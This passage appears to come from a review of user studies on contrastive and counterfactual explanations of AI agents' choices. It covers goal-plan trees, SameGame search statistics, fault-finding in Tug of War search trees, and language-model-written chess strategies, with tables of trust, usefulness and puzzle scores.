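*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested explanations that show how a game state would have to differ for a trained agent to act differently. These explanations helped people understand the agents' strategies. But people weren't satisfied with them, and the better understanding didn't help them choose the right agent for a particular task.

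Many studies measure only preference. An and colleagues asked for ratings, as did Krarup and colleagues. The titled chess players who judged BinProp's motifs chose between two explanations.

### How the foil shortens an explanation

Winikoff developed a way to generate contrastive explanations for agents that follow stored plans, then measured both preference and trust for these explanations. The method uses a goal-plan tree, with goals at the branching points and actions at the tips. Some goals require everything below them, while others require only one of several options, so the agent has to choose. A full explanation of an action lists what the agent wanted, believed and preferred on the way down to it. A contrastive explanation starts at the lowest goal that the action shares with the rejected alternative, because the agent chose between them there, and omits the reasons from higher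 up.

In the coffee example, the agent first chooses between the kitchen, Ann's office and the shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, so the agent then chooses between its own card and a colleague's. The table shows Winikoff's rules applied to two foils for the action of fetching the agent's own card.

| Reason | Foil: a colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It had a card of its own | Kept | Kept |
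| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was out | Dropped | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop | Dropped | Kept |

The explanation includes only two of the six reasons when the foil is the colleague's card. When the foil is the shop, the choice is at the top of the tree and the explanation includes all six, even though Ann's absence has no bearing on the shop. It also includes all six when the question names no foil.

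A contrastive explanation filters the reasons in the full one, so it can't be longer, and the only open question is how much shorter it is. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. The reduction depends on the length of the full explanation, so no single percentage describes it. Once the full explanation exceeds about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stays roughly constant, so the reduction keeps growing. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics problem.

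### What people preferred and what they trusted

Winikoff recruited people online to find out whether shorter explanations are better. Of the 161 who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check and 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations.

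People preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two situations and the full one in the next two, and showed no significant preference in the last two. In the third situation, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", while the full one also mentioned that the first side was ready. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which Winikoff suspects few people had in mind. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed to know that the first side was ready, which the filter had removed.

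The results for trust were more consistent. The table gives median trust on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. (A later passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are below the medians for no explanation either way.)

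In the third and fourth situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). In these same two situations, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

The evidence on understanding is weak. Winikoff asked people how well they understood the system but didn't test their understanding, and the two kinds of explanation differed significantly in only one of the six situations (p = 0.041). With six comparisons, one result like that could easily occur by chance.

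Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was a good result. The study doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would also increase trust in a system that was making mistakes, where more trust would be harmful.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, studied people's understanding of trained agents. In their first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. They ran another study with 49 people because people who see only one kind can't say which they prefer. Winikoff cites this work as another case where people's preferences didn't match what was effective.

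The spatula example suggests that an explainer should find out which foil the person has in mind. One way is to predict it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, trained a model to predict the answer that an average person would give, and used that answer as the foil. They then had 628 people choose exercises for others under one of five conditions:

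- no help from an AI system
- a recommendation with reasons in its favour only
- a recommendation contrasted with the predicted human answer
- a recommendation contrasted with a random alternative
- a recommendation contrasted with the person's own first answer

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer improved more at deciding unaided than people who saw only the reasons in favour, and they were no less accurate with the system's help. People learned about as much when the foil was their own answer, but they felt less competent and less independent when they had to commit to an answer first. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginally significant, so the choice of foil may matter less than the contrast itself. The study measured only short-term learning.

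### Which information people found useful

The people in Winikoff's study read about plans, but a search also produces statistics. *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) compared ways of explaining the choices of a Monte Carlo tree search. SameGame is a puzzle in which a player removes groups of same-coloured blocks from a board. A group of n blocks scores (n − 2)² points, so building up a large group before removing it often leads to a higher score.

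The researchers tested explanations that used search statistics (such as the best score found after a move), features of the board (such as the size of the largest group), or both. Each explanation covered the move alone, compared it with its alternatives, or followed the expected sequence of later moves. Twenty-two people rated each of the nine combinations for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What the explanation covers | Statistics | Board features | Both |
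|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The move and what follows | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

People found board features more useful than statistics, which supports Baier and Kaisers's proposal to describe a search in terms players already understand. Comparing a move with its alternatives raised ratings for all three types of information, most clearly when the explanation included statistics. A best score of 1,481, for example, is hard to interpret without the other moves' scores.

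The numbers are only a rough guide. Most respondents were AI experts who were new to the game. Each kind of explanation also appeared with a different board position, so some of the differences may come from the positions. People gave a single rating to the explanations of the recommended move and a rejected move together, so the study doesn't show which information works best for answering "why not?".

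### Finding faults in a search tree

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may want to check its reasoning for mistakes. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to do this by reading search trees. The agent plays Tug of War, a two-lane strategy game in which each player has a base at the end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce soldiers, which march down the lane and attack.

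The agent looks two rounds ahead. It doesn't have the rules of the game, so it uses a neural network to predict the result of each pair of actions. Because the predictions describe base health and numbers of soldiers, a person can check them against the rules without following the whole search.

Five people, all developers or designers of the system, spent about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. For each decision, they could see the agent's estimated chance of winning after each of 20 actions. They concentrated on decisions just before a sudden drop in these estimates and on those where the estimates varied widely between actions. They found several impossible predictions:

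- A base regained health, although damage in the game is permanent.
- The opponent had two soldiers of a type that it had no building to produce.
- The number of soldiers in one lane depended on what the players bought in the other.
- Play continued after the agent's base had fallen, and the agent still had a chance of winning.

The last mistake made the agent rank a losing action above one that was arguably better. A faithful answer to "why not the other action?" would therefore be unsound, because it would have to cite a future that can't happen.

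The study had no control group, but anyone can confirm that the faults exist by checking them against the rules. The study also shows that people can find such faults in a tree too large to read in full. It doesn't show whether the tree display was better than other methods, how many faults the group missed, or whether people who hadn't built the agent could do as well. It also doesn't show that the faults caused the losses. A script found the health error near the end of four of six lost games, but the researchers didn't run it on games the agent won.

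Later studies by the same group answer some of these questions. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 22 students with no expertise in AI. Half saw a search tree, and half saw an explanation that looked only one step ahead. Students who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and nine of those reported faults. The other students made 20 such comments, and four reported faults. These results are encouraging for search trees, but the groups were small, and the researchers also counted a comment as a fault report if the student only found the explanation confusing.

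*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger controlled experiment with 65 people who played strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same parts of the search tree, which contained ten known faults. About half also followed a structured review, adapted from a method the US Army uses to discuss training exercises. For the review, they worked through the tree one row at a time and wrote down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change.

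| | With structured review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a known fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review clearly helped people find more faults, though they also spent more time on the task. The experiment can't show how much the tree helped, because both groups had it. Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the faults, and the researchers had exaggerated some of those faults because people rarely noticed the originals in a pilot study. The display also showed only five of the 20 actions the agent had considered at each decision (the two best, the two worst and one from the middle), so people couldn't look up the other 15.

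In *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), users write rules such as "a base never gains health", and a program looks for violations in the saved search trees. Seven graduate students wrote 126 rules in sessions of up to two hours. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 were usually true and 16 were wrong. A violation of a wrong rule wouldn't indicate a fault.

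In one lost game, the agent's trees contained 103,520 predicted steps, and 26,540 of them included a false prediction that the enemy's top base gained health. Yet the agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents, so a false prediction in the tree doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. An intervention test could show whether such a prediction made the agent reject a particular action.

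### Playing better with a written strategy

For a chess player, a more natural test is whether the explanation leads to better moves. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tested written strategies for chess puzzles this way. The strategies mostly describe what to play rather than why another move is worse, so the test gives only indirect evidence about explanations of rejected moves. But the strategies include answers to the opponent's replies, and a "why not?" explanation often depends on such replies.

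For each puzzle, Stockfish builds a small tree containing the best move at each of the player's turns and the opponent's three best replies to it. A language model turns the tree into a short text. Another player, either a person or a language model, then tries to solve the puzzle with the text's help. The score comes from Stockfish's evaluation of the final position:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

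Here c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An equal position scores 0.5, and an advantage of three pawns scores about 0.75.

At each of the opponent's turns in the test, the player has to answer three different replies, and the puzzle continues from the one the player handled worst. A text that covers only the main line, in which each side plays its best move, can therefore score badly.

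The researchers gave 100 puzzles to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. "Concepts" in the table are keywords for the ideas in a puzzle, such as "fork".

| What the player received | o3's score | gpt-oss-120b's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| The raw tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's text based on the concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
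| o3's text based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same text after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| gpt-oss-120b's text based on the tree | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| The same text after revision | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| Best possible play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Putting the tree into words usually lost a little information. The first version of o3's text gave o3 a gain of 0.191 over no help, compared with 0.229 for the raw tree. The loss disappeared after o3 criticised and rewrote its text three times. The same procedure made gpt-oss-120b's text worse, because the model added long and often incorrect analysis.

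Concepts alone made almost no difference to o3. They helped gpt-oss-120b, but o3's text about them helped it more, partly because o3 had added specific moves. Some of these moves were wrong. In one puzzle, both models recommended a capture by the queen, although Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king.

This doesn't settle whether an explanation should name an idea. "Fork" labels a puzzle, whereas the motifs that Press and Golubev tested have to distinguish one move's results from another's. The main benefit of an idea should appear in new positions, but Cui and colleagues tested players only on the puzzle that the text described.

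Thirty university students then tried 30 puzzles from a chess book for children. Each student worked on ten without help, ten with the book's solutions and ten with texts by o3. The table includes o3's results on the same puzzles, for which the best possible score is 0.722.

| Player and test | No help | Book's solution | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
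| o3, three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |
| Students, main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| o3, main line only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. They did better with o3's texts on the main line, but better with the book when the test included other replies. The second difference is only 0.018, and the students' scores varied widely, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a short statement of the main idea may prepare people for unexpected replies better than a list of moves does. For one puzzle, the book says that temporarily giving up the queen wins a piece, because a knight fork then wins the queen back. The o3 text goes through three replies and mistakenly calls a black knight a pawn, which one student noticed.

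The results also show a risk in using language models in place of people. A researcher who tested the texts only on o3 would conclude that o3's texts are better than the book's in both tests. A model's score also depends on how well it already plays. In Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly, it scored only 0.453 with the raw tree. The best possible score was 0.651, and o3 should have come much closer to it by simply following the tree. Cui and colleagues suspect that it treats the tree as a hint and otherwise relies on its own ability.

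### Help from explanations that misreport the search

People may value an explanation even when it is plainly wrong. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands included a deliberately misleading explanation in their survey. It gave the recommended move's disadvantages as reasons to play it and a rejected move's advantages as reasons to avoid it. People still rated it 3.55 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.45 for usefulness, while the genuine explanations based on statistics averaged only 2.47 for usefulness. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and discouraged people from checking it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

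Better performance isn't evidence of faithfulness either. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a language model added common-sense knowledge to the explanations, and this knowledge could help people learn even if the recommendation didn't depend on it. Cui and colleagues call a text faithful if a player can use it to recover Stockfish's moves. But they build their tree by asking Stockfish for its best move in one position after another, so the tree may not match what Stockfish examined when it chose the first move, though this hardly matters to a player.

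Finding a fault in the agent is different, because the fault may exist only in the agent's predictions, like the bridge wrongly marked as closed on the delivery planner's map. If an explainer simulated a rejected action in the real Tug of War game, the enemy's base would stay damaged, and the explanation would not show the agent's false prediction that the base regains health. A written summary could hide the same fault by leaving out that part of the tree. Cui and colleagues found that language models sometimes omit branches in longer puzzles.

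None of these studies gave people a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same rejection and then tested how well they could predict the agent's next choice. The SameGame survey comes closest because it included a misleading explanation, but the researchers only asked people to rate it.
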